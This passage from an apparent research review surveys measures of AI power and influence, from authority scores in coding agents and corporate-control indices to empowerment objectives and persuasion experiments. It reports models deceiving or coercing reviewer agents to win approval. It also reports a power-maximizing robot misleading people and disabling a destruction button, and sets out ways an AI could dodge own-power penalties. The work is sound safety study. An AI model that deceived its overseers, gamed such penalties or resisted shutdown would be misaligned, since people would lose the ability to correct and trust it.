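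Coupled influence is the same problem as the two-firm case, and testing groups solves it. In a scene with a robot and seven pedestrians, the individual measure showed the robot restricting three of them, while the group measure showed it restricting all seven. A ranking that starts with solo and coupled influence and then adds mediated influence agreed closely with Shapley rankings and may need fewer comparisons.

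The measure has the wrong sign, though, for an AI that builds up other people. An agent that leaves others with more moves gets a negative score, which George and colleagues call courteous, and the ranking procedure discards it. Lending a firm a warehouse would presumably count as courteous. The measure is better suited to Turner's clinginess problem, where the AI restrains people, than to cases where it works through them.

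Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea that having more options isn't always useful. In their toy example, one player steps on a key that opens a door, which makes a second player much more likely to head for the door. They credit the first player with the increase in the second player's certainty, calculated from the entropy of the second player's action probabilities. If a player goes from four equally likely actions to two, its uncertainty falls from 2 bits to 1, and the player who caused the change gets 1 bit of credit.

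In a game where players must surround an apple together, such credit was generally associated with better prospects for the team. This wasn't true in a game of tag, where the prey fled when a predator approached, so its behavior became more predictable as its prospects got worse. Someone at gunpoint is also very predictable, so the measure would show that an AI had influenced the office manager, but not whether it had used a clear explanation or a threat. The measure also requires the probabilities of her possible actions, which researchers can read from a trained program but not from a person.

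### Shared files, permissions and approvals

Security engineers usually can't predict how each agent will respond, so they look at what the system permits. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second can read, such as a queue of pending jobs. He also draws links in both directions between agents that can message each other directly, because an agent that delegates a task will read whatever comes back.

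Parisel's graph includes a link between two agents only if it spans enough of the organization. He measures the span by how far apart the resources the agents can use are on a chart of departments, and increases it by up to a factor of two for sensitive resources. In his example, one agent writes financial rate data and another reads a software signing key in the engineering department. They share a queue, and the span between them is 0.22, which just reaches the threshold. Another agent decides on software releases, and the agent that requested a release reads the decision. That link spans only 0.014, so the graph omits it, even though the decision may determine what the requesting agent can do. A separate test identifies agents that can influence whoever approves their access.

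An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach through a chain of links. Parisel presents this as a worst case and doesn't take a link as proof that one agent can command another. Like joint power, the measure ignores whether the other agent would cooperate. If the AI writes the spreadsheet that the stock macro reads, the macro's permissions count toward the AI's total, provided the link reaches the threshold. But a holder that has stopped reading anything the AI writes drops out of the graph, however much the AI did to build it up, so an AI could lower its score by cutting the connection.

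Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, ask which combinations of participants can bring about a given outcome, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. They call each participant, whether a person or a program, a principal. For each outcome, they look for groups that can achieve it but could not if they lost any member. A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if the smallest such group it belongs to has two members, 1/3 if that group has three, and so on. Its authority is its average score over a list of 599 outcomes.

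In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with the setting that asks the user for approval, the assistant could achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user. Its authority is

$$\frac{318+279/2}{599}=0.764$$

and the user's is 0.233. With full access the assistant can achieve all 599 alone and scores 1. The system as a whole can do only two more things than before, so the setting mainly removes the user's part in decisions.

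These scores don't have to add up to 1, which makes them much better than shares at showing that capacity has spread. In the warehouse case, the AI and both firms each score 1/2. In the payroll case, the manager's score rises from 0 to 1 while the AI's stays at 1. Chen and colleagues call this replication, and they found it in two coding agents. In Codex, every assistant the main one creates has the same authority of 0.764. In OpenCode, a helper meant for exploring code could achieve everything the main agent could.

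Separation differs from replication in that a new participant becomes necessary. For example, adding a model-based reviewer to the most permissive setting of Google's Gemini CLI cut the assistant's authority from 0.916 to 0.468 and gave the reviewer 0.450, without changing what the system could do overall.

Separation protects people only if the second participant might refuse. Chen and colleagues count each reviewer as a separate principal regardless of how independent or careful it is, and they note that people accept most permission requests. A user whom the assistant has persuaded to approve everything would still be counted as holding half the authority. Their scores also measure what is possible in particular versions of the software, not how likely or harmful it is. A newly discovered route could raise a participant's score or make a reviewer unnecessary.

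### Control of companies

Economists have dealt with power held through others for much longer, because large shareholders rarely own everything directly. Suppose an investor owns 51% of one firm, which owns 51% of a second. Her economic share of the second firm is 0.51 × 0.51, or about 26%. But her majority lets her choose the first firm's board, which controls the second firm. If each firm's business is worth 100 million, she has a claim to about 77 million and control over 200 million.

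*The network of global corporate control* (2011) starts from this majority rule. If v_j is the value of firm j, and C_ij is 1 when i holds a majority of j and 0 otherwise, then the value that i controls is

$$c_i=\sum_j C_{ij}\,(v_j+c_j)$$

For the investor, this comes to 200 million. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2011 study found that 737 shareholders, about 0.6% of the total, controlled nearly 80% of the operating revenue of transnational corporations.

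The formula fails when ownership is circular. If two firms each hold a majority of the other, each controls 100 million plus whatever the other controls, and no finite numbers satisfy both equations. The 2011 study developed a correction because the basic formula badly overestimates control in and above such loops. An AI that advises the managers who give it instructions is in a similar loop, and a measure that passes power along every link could count the same influence repeatedly.

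A majority rule also ignores everyone below the threshold. If three shareholders have 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes, none has a majority, but any two do. The Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to votes, gives each of them 1/3, so the 2% shareholder has as much voting power as each of the others.

Another approach reduces influence with distance. *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) describes the balance between direct and indirect ownership as unsettled and leaves it to a parameter α between 0 and 1. In the 51% example, the investor's hold over the second firm is 0.26α, or at most 26%, whereas the majority rule gives her complete control of that firm from the same shareholdings.

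Newer indices combine voting with chains of ownership. The Network Power Index adds up shareholders' votes in random order until the total passes a threshold such as 50%. The shareholder whose votes pass the threshold gets control, which then passes down the chain, and the index averages many such runs. Abeltino and colleagues point out that it identifies whoever is at the top but misses the firms in between. A companion measure, Network Power Flow, records how much value passes through each intermediary. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) uses the two together to trace who controls foreign investments and which intermediaries convey that control. One would also want both measures for an AI working through an organization, since the organization may use its position for its own purposes.

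Abeltino and colleagues also review a method that finds the cheapest set of shares to buy in order to control a chosen firm. In the 51% example, a buyer can gain control of the second firm by buying a majority of the first. The method is closer to attainable utility than the other indices are because it measures what a buyer could control, but it assumes that prices are fixed and that nobody resists the purchase.

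Lawmakers have had to settle for a definition that people can apply. Rule 13d-3 under the US Securities Exchange Act, which covers the disclosure of large shareholdings, treats people as beneficial owners of a share if they can, alone or with others, vote it or direct how someone else votes it. That power may be indirect and rest on a contract, an understanding or a relationship. The rule also counts shares that a person has the right to acquire within 60 days, much as attainable utility counts help that the AI could request but hasn't.

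A fund manager who votes as instructed therefore adds to the instructing person's holding, while a shareholder who is persuaded to vote the same way generally doesn't. The own-power penalty makes almost the same distinction between the firm that obeys any request and the one that simply believes in the AI's project. Unlike the penalty, the rule still counts people as owners if they use a trust or similar device to shed ownership on paper as part of a scheme to avoid disclosure. Applying that provision to an AI would require evidence of why it gave up control, which none of the formulas includes.

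### Agents, responses and counterfactuals

The measures also give different results when an AI founds a firm that does the AI's task and takes no requests. The AI owns no shares in the firm, exchanges no messages with it and can no longer do the task itself.

| Measure | What it counts | What someone has to know | What the AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, Shapley | Shares of a result | The result with different participants missing | 0 |
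| Effects through other agents | Changes that one action caused | How everyone would have reacted to another action | The founding gets the full effect |
| Action-space reduction | Moves that others lose | Everyone's possible and expected moves | 0, unless it blocks someone |
| Information-based influence | Others' certainty about what to do | The probabilities of their actions | 0 once contact ends |
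| Influence graph | Permissions within reach | Who can write, read and send messages | Only its own permissions |
| Principal authority | Outcomes it can help achieve | Every route to each outcome | 0 for this task |
| Company control | Votes | Who owns which shares | 0 |

Only the causal measure records the AI's part, because it measures what the founding changed. The other measures describe the present, in which the AI has lost its influence over the firm. Designers who care about transferred capacity would need at least two numbers, one for what the AI brought about and one for how much the firm can now do.

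Even the causal measure works only if its model includes the firm before the AI founds it. Every measure starts from a list of agents, and changing that list can change the result even if everything else stays the same. If firm B in the warehouse case splits into two interchangeable subsidiaries, the AI's Shapley share rises from 2/3 to 3/4 and C's falls from 1/6 to 1/12. The Owen value restores the original shares, but only if someone knows that the subsidiaries belong together. Two reviewers running on the same model raise a similar problem because they may make the same mistakes.

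The measures also depend on a model of how the agents respond. Parisel avoids predictions by assuming the worst, which would make an AI that can email the whole company look enormously powerful. The causal and information-based methods need detailed predictions. Researchers can get these in simulations, including those that put other agents' power into an AI's objective, but a company has no such predictions for its office manager. The AI that works with her every day may predict her better than anyone else, so the designers might have to rely on the AI's own account of its influence.

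Someone then has to choose an alternative to compare with the present. George and colleagues have everyone stand still, Lu and colleagues remove an agent or change its model, and Triantafyllou and colleagues substitute a different action. For an AI that may have placed capacity in others, a natural choice is to remove the AI and keep everything it has set up. In the payroll case the staff still get paid, and in the last example the firm carries on with the task. Leave-one-out gives the AI a 0 in both cases, meaning that switching it off would not stop its project.

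## Simulations in which other agents' power enters the objective

In a simulation, researchers write or train every agent's response rule, so they can measure what each agent could do and include that measure in an AI's objective. Some have penalized the power that one agent holds over another. Others have rewarded an AI for giving people more power, which could encourage the transfers that a penalty on the AI's own power misses.

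### Penalizing power over a teammate

A group of agents can produce more on an assembly line than by working separately, but the line stops if any one of them fails. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents that would give up some output to depend less on each other. They measure the power of agent j over agent i as the most that j could cost i by doing its worst for a single step, after which everyone behaves normally again:

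$$\text{power}(i,j\mid s)=U_i(s)-\min_{a_j}U_i(s,a_j)$$

U_i(s) is the task reward that i expects from state s if everyone behaves as usual, and U_i(s,a_j) is the reward it expects if j first takes action a_j. If all of j's actions are equally bad for i, j has no power over i, because j's choice makes no difference to i's expected reward.

Each agent maximizes its task reward minus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the power that teammates have over the agent, summed over time and averaged across teammates. In one small game, a player can take a safe action worth 2 or a risky one worth 3, which an opponent can reduce to 0. The penalty lowers the value of the risky action to 3 − 3λ, so the player chooses the safe action when λ is above 1/3.

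The penalty applies in every state, including states the agents would normally never reach. If it applied only at the start, the agents would stop guarding against a teammate once that teammate had failed, and would go back to the assembly line. Li and Dennis also proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in which each agent balances reward and power as well as it can, given what the others do. In the proof, they treated the penalty as a small chance that a teammate turns hostile for one step, which led them to a training method that occasionally replaces a teammate's action with a hostile one. Their other method, PRIM, calculates the power at every step and subtracts it from the reward.

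The researchers tested both in a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a pot in the middle, and each also has a private pot farther away. In 105 steps, the cooks can make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot, but then the other can ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight. In a second version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. The researchers set λ to 0.25 in the ordinary kitchen and 0.0001 in the explosive one.

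| Kitchen and training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary, hostile actions | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Ordinary, PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive, hostile actions | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosive, PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

The figures are averages over five runs, and the power figures are totals over all steps, so they can exceed the task reward. PRIM reduced the reward by about 10% in both kitchens and removed nearly all the risk of an explosion. Training with hostile actions did much worse in the explosive kitchen, where agents encountered a hostile action only about once in 10,000 steps.

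Suppose an AI depends on the office manager for a payroll that is worth 10 to it, and the payroll fails if she refuses today. Her power over the AI is 10, so at λ = 0.25 the AI loses 2.5. How likely she is to refuse doesn't matter, because the calculation uses the worst action she could take. This penalty therefore discourages an AI from relying on someone who would not affect an own-power penalty.

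The AI could avoid the penalty by running the payroll itself, but it could also train a second employee to step in. If refusing is the worst either employee can do, one refusal now does no harm and the penalty disappears. The AI has then placed the same capacity in two people instead of one. It could also install software that blocks every payment except the ones the AI wants, which restrains the first employee much as a clingy AI would. Averaging power across teammates also weakens the penalty. If nine other people in the office have no influence on the payroll, the first employee's power of 10 becomes an average of 1, and the penalty falls to 0.25. Li and Dennis left the best way of combining several teammates' power to future work, along with deviations that last longer than one step.

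Designers could reverse the measure and penalize the AI's power over her. The penalty would then include the harm the AI could do with one misleading message, which grows with her trust in the AI. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (Piazza, Karimia and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to communication, because a misaligned agent can exploit teammates who assume that everyone is cooperating. Penalizing the AI's power over her protects her from the AI but doesn't limit what the two of them might do to others. If she would follow any instruction that doesn't leave her worse off, the AI can use her freely without penalty.

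### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, give an AI, which they call a robot, no task of its own. Its only reward is human power. It doesn't try to learn what people actually want, because goals change and behavior doesn't reliably reveal them. Instead, it estimates how many different goals each person could reach if she had them:

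$$W_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g V_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

V_h(s,g) is the probability that person h would reach goal g from state s if she wanted to. Someone who can choose among four certain outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. Raising V_h to the exponent ζ, which Heitzig and Potham usually set to 2, favors reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 0 bits because the sum inside the logarithm is 4 × (1/2)² = 1.

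The robot uses a model of a person who sometimes acts out of habit, sometimes picks the wrong option and may be mistaken about what others will do, whereas attainable utility assumes that she pursues each goal ideally. This affects how many choices the robot offers her. The best number is roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β describes how reliably she picks the option she wants. If β is 2 and ζ is 2, the robot offers about six options, because the extra mistakes caused by a longer menu would outweigh the benefit of more choice.

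To combine people's power, the robot uses

$$U_r(s)=-\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s)}\Big)^{\eta}$$

where ξ sets the aversion to inequality between people and η, slightly above 1, discourages trading power at one time for power at another. At ξ = 1, if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain for a single other person who already has at least 1 bit can make up for it. Gains for two people can, if each rises from 1 bit to more than 2. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a similar formula from axioms and show that a person's last bit is safe against gains for up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each. Protecting it against 1,000 such people would require a ξ of about 10.

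The robot also has an incentive to make commitments. In the 2025 version, it assumes that a person expects the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham chose this assumption for the incentive it creates, not because it is realistic. Suppose the robot can do task A or task B, and she has two buttons. With ζ = 2, its options are:

- It does one of the tasks without waiting for her. She gets that outcome whatever she wants, so she has 0 bits.
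- It secretly decides what each button will do. She has to guess, so she gets what she wants half the time and has −1 bit.
- It labels the buttons and binds itself to the labels. If she is fully rational, she has 1 bit.

The 2026 paper replaces the worst-case assumption with a model of what the person believes about the robot. It proves that, with a single, perfectly rational person, committing at once to whatever the robot would have done anyway is at least as good as not doing so.

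Most of the evidence comes from small situations like this one, which Heitzig and Potham worked out mathematically. When a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, the robot asks for confirmation twice before it obeys. (In the 2026 version, which also counts the delay as a loss, it asks once.) The robot will give her a pill that would put her in a permanent coma, but only if she is extremely unlikely to take it.

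The one learning experiment used a small grid with a robot and a simulated person behind a locked door. The robot received reward only for the person's power, with every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The result is encouraging, but the grid had only one person, so the experiment did not test the rule about inequality.

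### What else the robot does to increase human power

In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot can choose what two people believe about each other. Each person can cooperate or defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector reaches her goal for certain and the cooperator has a 1/3 chance. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance, and if both defect, each has a 1/6 chance. A person who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, since 1/3 is more than 1/6. The robot therefore makes each believe that the other will defect. Both then cooperate, and the sum the robot tries to keep low, Σ 2^(−W), falls from 10 under correct beliefs to about 3.6.

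Both people are better protected than the loser would have been, but the robot has misled them. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for differences between what people believe about others and what the robot predicts.

The formula leads the robot to redistribute resources. The robot usually splits resources equally, but concentrates them if power rises steeply enough with each additional unit. For example, with two people and ξ = 1, the robot gives everything to one of them if a person with a share m of the resources has m² bits of power.

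The robot can also end up more powerful than the person it is helping. In another example, it opens boxes of switches that control different parts of the world. Fewer than half the switches in each box have labels a human can read. The robot gives the person those switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches she can't use would delay the next box. An own-power penalty would discourage this, since the robot controls the switches it keeps.

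The robot usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It is more likely to leave a pause button working. In a calculation from the 2026 paper, the robot's help raises a person's baseline power from 90 to 100. If there is a non-negligible chance that she destroys the robot, it keeps the pause button working only when the chance that she presses the button at each opportunity is below about 1 in 11.

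Heitzig and Potham think it's unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. That defense depends on the metric measuring human power correctly. They have the robot maximize the metric only loosely, partly because they expect the metric to miss some aspects of power.

### Rewarding human power when the person is compliant

In the payroll lessons example, the manager might want any of four outcomes: to pay the staff on time, pay them late, add a bonus or hold the money back. Before the lessons, the AI pays everyone on time and takes no requests. The manager gets that outcome whatever she wants, so she has 0 bits over these four goals. The lessons let her run the payroll herself, and the AI always asks her to pay on time.

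| After the lessons, the manager | Chance of each outcome if she wants it | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| Decides for herself | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits |
| Obeys the AI half the time, whatever she wants | 1, ½, ½, ½ | 0.81 bits |
| Always obeys the AI | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits |
| Sincerely agrees with the AI's project | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits |

An AI rewarded for human power gains nothing by training someone who always obeys it, and would do better to leave her free to decide. But it gets the full reward for training a manager it has persuaded to support it, because the reward measures her ability to achieve any goal she might have, and persuasion changes only which goal she has. She could still withhold the money if she wanted to.

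This blind spot matters if designers add the reward to an AI that has a task and a penalty on its own power, though it hardly matters for a robot with no project of its own. As with the firm that helps only with the task, the AI incurs no penalty for training its supporter. Training her also advances its task and earns it a bonus for her 2 bits.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* also suggests using human power as a constraint, so that an AI could assist a particular person as long as total human power didn't fall in the long run. A supporter's gain could then offset someone else's loss. Suppose the manager and a colleague start with 1 bit each, and the AI raises the manager to 3. The colleague can then fall to 0.19 bits at ξ = 1, but only to 0.8 at ξ = 5, before the total drops below its starting value. Strong inequality aversion therefore limits how much the AI can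 give power to one person at another's expense, but it doesn't stop the AI from increasing its supporters' power when nobody else loses any.

Designers could detect sincere conviction only by comparing what happens with what the person originally wanted. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) applies this approach to an AI that only gives advice. It assumes that the person has one set of preferences and defines her loss as the gap between what she could have attained at the start and what she actually gets. It also requires the AI's power to be zero if its messages have no effect, and equal to that of an agent acting directly if she complies fully. Under that rule, persuading a minister to do everything the AI says would count as much as holding the minister's office, which is what Turner's claim about successors required. But this approach requires someone to know her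 original preferences, which Heitzig and Potham designed their metric to avoid.

Dependence on the AI causes a different problem. While the AI is running, a payroll program that only it can repair gives the manager as much power as lessons do. To address this, Heitzig and Potham have the AI assume a small chance at each step that it will break down or turn against people. Lessons are then worth more than the program, because the manager keeps the skill if the AI fails.

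The effect of placing capacity in institutions or tools depends on what people can do with them. A road raises human power if people can drive on it, while a stock macro that nobody can change may add nothing. An organization counts only through the people whose options it widens or narrows, though a footnote in the 2026 paper suggests measuring what groups could achieve for collective goals. Heitzig and Potham did not study how one person's position lets her affect other people's power, which is much of what matters when an AI gets its supporter promoted.

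### When helping one person takes control from another

Some earlier researchers measured human power by "empowerment", which is how much an observer can learn from a person's actions about where she will end up. If four moves lead to four different places and she makes each equally often, her empowerment is 2 bits. If they all lead to the same place, it is 0. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) is a later attempt to connect this measure with measures that count goals.

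An assistant can increase one person's empowerment by reducing someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a 5 × 5 grid with walls, movable boxes, an assistant, a user and a bystander. The two simulated people walk toward goals that reappear elsewhere once they reach them. The researchers trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. Neither kind received a reward for the bystander's empowerment.

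If J_B is the bystander's empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps counting for less, then the assistant's effect on the bystander is

$$D_B=J_B(\text{random assistant})-J_B(\text{trained assistant})$$

A positive value means the trained assistant leaves the bystander with less control than an assistant acting at random would. Each row of the table gives the share of 100 layouts in which this happened.

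| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The objective made little difference for the weaker assistants but a very large one for the strongest. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant inferring goals treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it already allows for interference. More capable assistants weren't always more harmful, perhaps because an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without blocking anyone.

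In the layouts with the largest losses, some assistants stopped on the bystander's goal or narrowed a passage and stood in it. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because the user had no reason to go there. This counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box. Against the do-nothing baseline used in AUP, the trained assistant would have caused no loss. The percentages may therefore include help the assistant withheld as well as control it took away.

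Yang and colleagues also proved that the bystander ends up with less control if the trained assistant chooses harmful trade-offs more often than the random one, and if the bystander loses more from these trade-offs in total than it gains from everything else the assistant does differently. An assistant could cause this loss without having a goal that concerns the bystander, for example by closing a doorway to save the user a few steps.

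Yang and colleagues tried only one remedy, which was to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant serving only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also collected more reward, but the user collected significantly less. Yang and colleagues note that weighting the two people equally is only one choice, and that with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

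A simple sum also doesn't account for who gains. If the user goes from 2 bits to 3 and the bystander from 1 to 0, the total is still 3. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule with ξ = 1, the same change is a loss, because the sum the robot tries to keep low rises from 0.75 to 1.125. Using their rule in Yang and colleagues' grid would properly test its inequality aversion.

In the experiments, the original objective rewards an assistant for placing capacity in a compliant user. Empowerment is estimated by trying each possible first move equally often and then having everyone move at random. A user who always follows the assistant therefore scores as high as an independent one in the same position, and the assistant gets the same reward for clearing either user's path. The objective might not reward this under the formal definition, where empowerment depends on the actions people actually take. Someone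 who always goes where the assistant wants would then have 0 bits, however many paths are open. The joint objective has the same fault, because it discourages the assistant from taking control away from the bystander but still rewards it for empowering a user who does what it wants.

None of the experiments discussed here tests an AI that is penalized for its own power and can place power in real people or institutions. Li and Dennis penalize other agents' power, and all their players are trained agents. Heitzig and Potham's robot is not penalized for its own power, and the person in their grid is a program. Both people in Yang and colleagues' grid are also programs, which follow path-planning software and never adapt to the assistant. That grid would still be a reasonable place to start. Researchers could give the assistant a task and an AUP penalty, let it make requests of the user, and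 vary which requests she grants. They could then check whether the assistant increases the user's power when she grants only requests that help with its task, as the formal argument predicts.

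## Controlled tests of whether language models can move people and other agents

Researchers decide how the other agents in a simulation respond, but a language model at work can place capacity in an office manager or a reviewing program only if it can get them to act. Several large experiments have measured how often such attempts succeed.

### Influence between agents

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, paired language models and told one of them, the influencer, to get a particular result from the other, the target. They built five environments:

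- A compliance agent reviews a software feature that breaks a data protection policy.
- A code reviewer checks a release that contains a subtle flaw.
- A methodology reviewer checks a scientific report that silently departs from the analysis plan its authors registered in advance.
- Two assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users.
- Two research agents share a forum, and one has a hidden goal of redirecting the other's research.

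In the three review environments, the influencer wants approval for something the target has good grounds to reject, and each agent sends at most four messages. Reviewers approved about 8% of requests in baseline runs, where the influencer presents the request without arguing for it and accepts the decision. In the other runs, the influencer has instructions to persuade, deceive or coerce. The first four environments used six models as influencers and three as targets, with about 100 runs for each combination of models, scenario and instruction. These runs produced more than 52,000 usable transcripts.

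The table shows how many percentage points each kind of influence added to the approval rate in the review environments.

| Kind of influence | Effect of the prompt | Effect in runs with an attempt | Adjusted effect of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 18.9 | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| Deception | 31.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 |
| Coercion | 5.7 | 15.0 | 9.5 |

The effect of the prompt is the difference between all runs with an influence prompt and the baseline, including runs where the influencer refused or did something else. It estimates what happens when someone deploys a model with such instructions. The effect in runs with an attempt excludes runs where the influencer didn't use the assigned method or broke another rule, for example by lying when told to persuade. The two figures differ most for coercion, largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs.

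The 15-point estimate for coercion is probably too high, because only a fifth of the coercion runs passed the filter, and the models that went ahead may have differed from the others in ways that also affected approval. Smith and colleagues therefore calculated an adjusted figure from all usable runs, dividing the prompt's effect on approval by its effect on how often influencers attempted coercion. The coercion prompt raised approval by 5.9 points and the share of runs with a threat by 61.6 points, which gives roughly 9.5 points per attempt (0.059 / 0.616).

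This calculation assumes that the prompt affects approval only through attempts, but approval also rose in runs where the influencer had the prompt and made no attempt. One likely reason is that a baseline run ends with the reviewer's first decision, while an influencer with a prompt can continue after a rejection. Allowing for this reduces the adjusted figures to about 6 points for coercion and 36 for deception, and leaves the persuasion figure unchanged.

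The three kinds of influence also overlapped. The persuasion prompt forbade made-up claims, but 57% of the persuasion runs contained a false claim, and those runs produced 62% of the approvals. The 18.9 points therefore measure the effect of telling a model to persuade, including when it does so dishonestly. Honest persuasion may work about as well, since the figure is 17.7 points without the runs where graders found deception.

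The threats themselves probably achieved little. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made one in the review environments, yet it got approval in 18% of its coercion runs. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its runs and also got approval in 18%. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80% of the time. A penalty on an AI's own power counts blackmail heavily because a victim might help with almost any goal, but leverage over these reviewers would have been of little use.

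The effects also varied widely between settings. The deception prompt added 37 points in the privacy review but only 14 in the methodology review. In the scheduling negotiations, influencers with the persuasion prompt got their preferred slot in 36% of runs, compared with 3% at baseline. But 35% of the negotiations ended without a meeting, most often because Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered a compromise and the influencer turned it down. When the preferred slot is scored as 1, an acceptable slot as 0.5, and a costly slot or no meeting as 0, the persuasion prompt produced no average gain, while the deception prompt produced a gain of 0.29.

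Smith and colleagues tested only persuasion in the research environment. This environment is the closest to placing capacity in another agent, because the target goes on to do work that serves the influencer's goal. A language model graded how far the target's research had moved in the intended direction. Substantial shifts were 21 percentage points more common with the influence prompt, and more than 62 points more common when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to influence a copy of itself. The use of a copy may not explain that result, since Sonnet also did well against at least one other model. Several influencers, including GPT-5.4, had little or no detectable effect.

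These results help estimate the AI's measured power. Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 10 to an AI if a reviewer approves a request. On the averages above, submitting the request normally is worth about 0.8, and deceiving the reviewer raises that to about 3.9. Attainable utility includes the 3.9 as soon as the AI can talk to the reviewer. Using that influence then adds almost nothing to the penalty, as with the office manager who will be at her desk tomorrow.

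### Getting people to act

People are harder to study because someone may agree with a chatbot and then do nothing, so the most useful experiments count money and signatures. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a text conversation, each of 2,888 people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, compared with a control group that chatted about a non-political topic.

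Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a larger study of petitions, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK, a model tried to persuade people to sign a real petition with their own name and email address, on subjects such as voting reform or the treatment of pigs. In the first experiment, people who talked to the persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than those who had a neutral chat. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

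The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight of the second, though with so few conditions a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. But the two effects also appeared mainly in different people, with opinions moving among those who had not supported the petition and signatures rising among those who already had.

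An AI looking for help may therefore not need to change anyone's mind. It could find people who already agree with its project and get them to act, which would barely affect a penalty on its own power.

But the participants had little to lose by signing a petition or giving up part of a £1 bonus, whereas an office manager who changes how her company pays its staff could lose her job. They were also paid to take part, so they had a reason to keep talking.

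In a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument.

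That reassurance may not apply in an office. People may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but a manager who uses an AI for payroll brings up payroll with it every month. Also, Kalla's experiment measured opinions, which the petition results suggest are a poor guide to action.

How convincing people find an AI may also be a poor guide to whether it changes what they do. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated AI advisers as more convincing and trustworthy than human ones, but donated no differently from people who had received no advice. Claude may have got a different result in the canvassing experiment because it was explicitly instructed to raise donations, whereas the AIs in Cheung's study acted as advisers.

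*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over to the real world. But an AI that needs one manager's help only has to persuade that manager, and the absence of mass persuasion is weak evidence about whether it could.

### Whether the influence lasts

An AI can draw on someone's help later only if that person remains willing. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months after the canvassing experiment, they could detect no lasting effect from either Claude or the canvassers.

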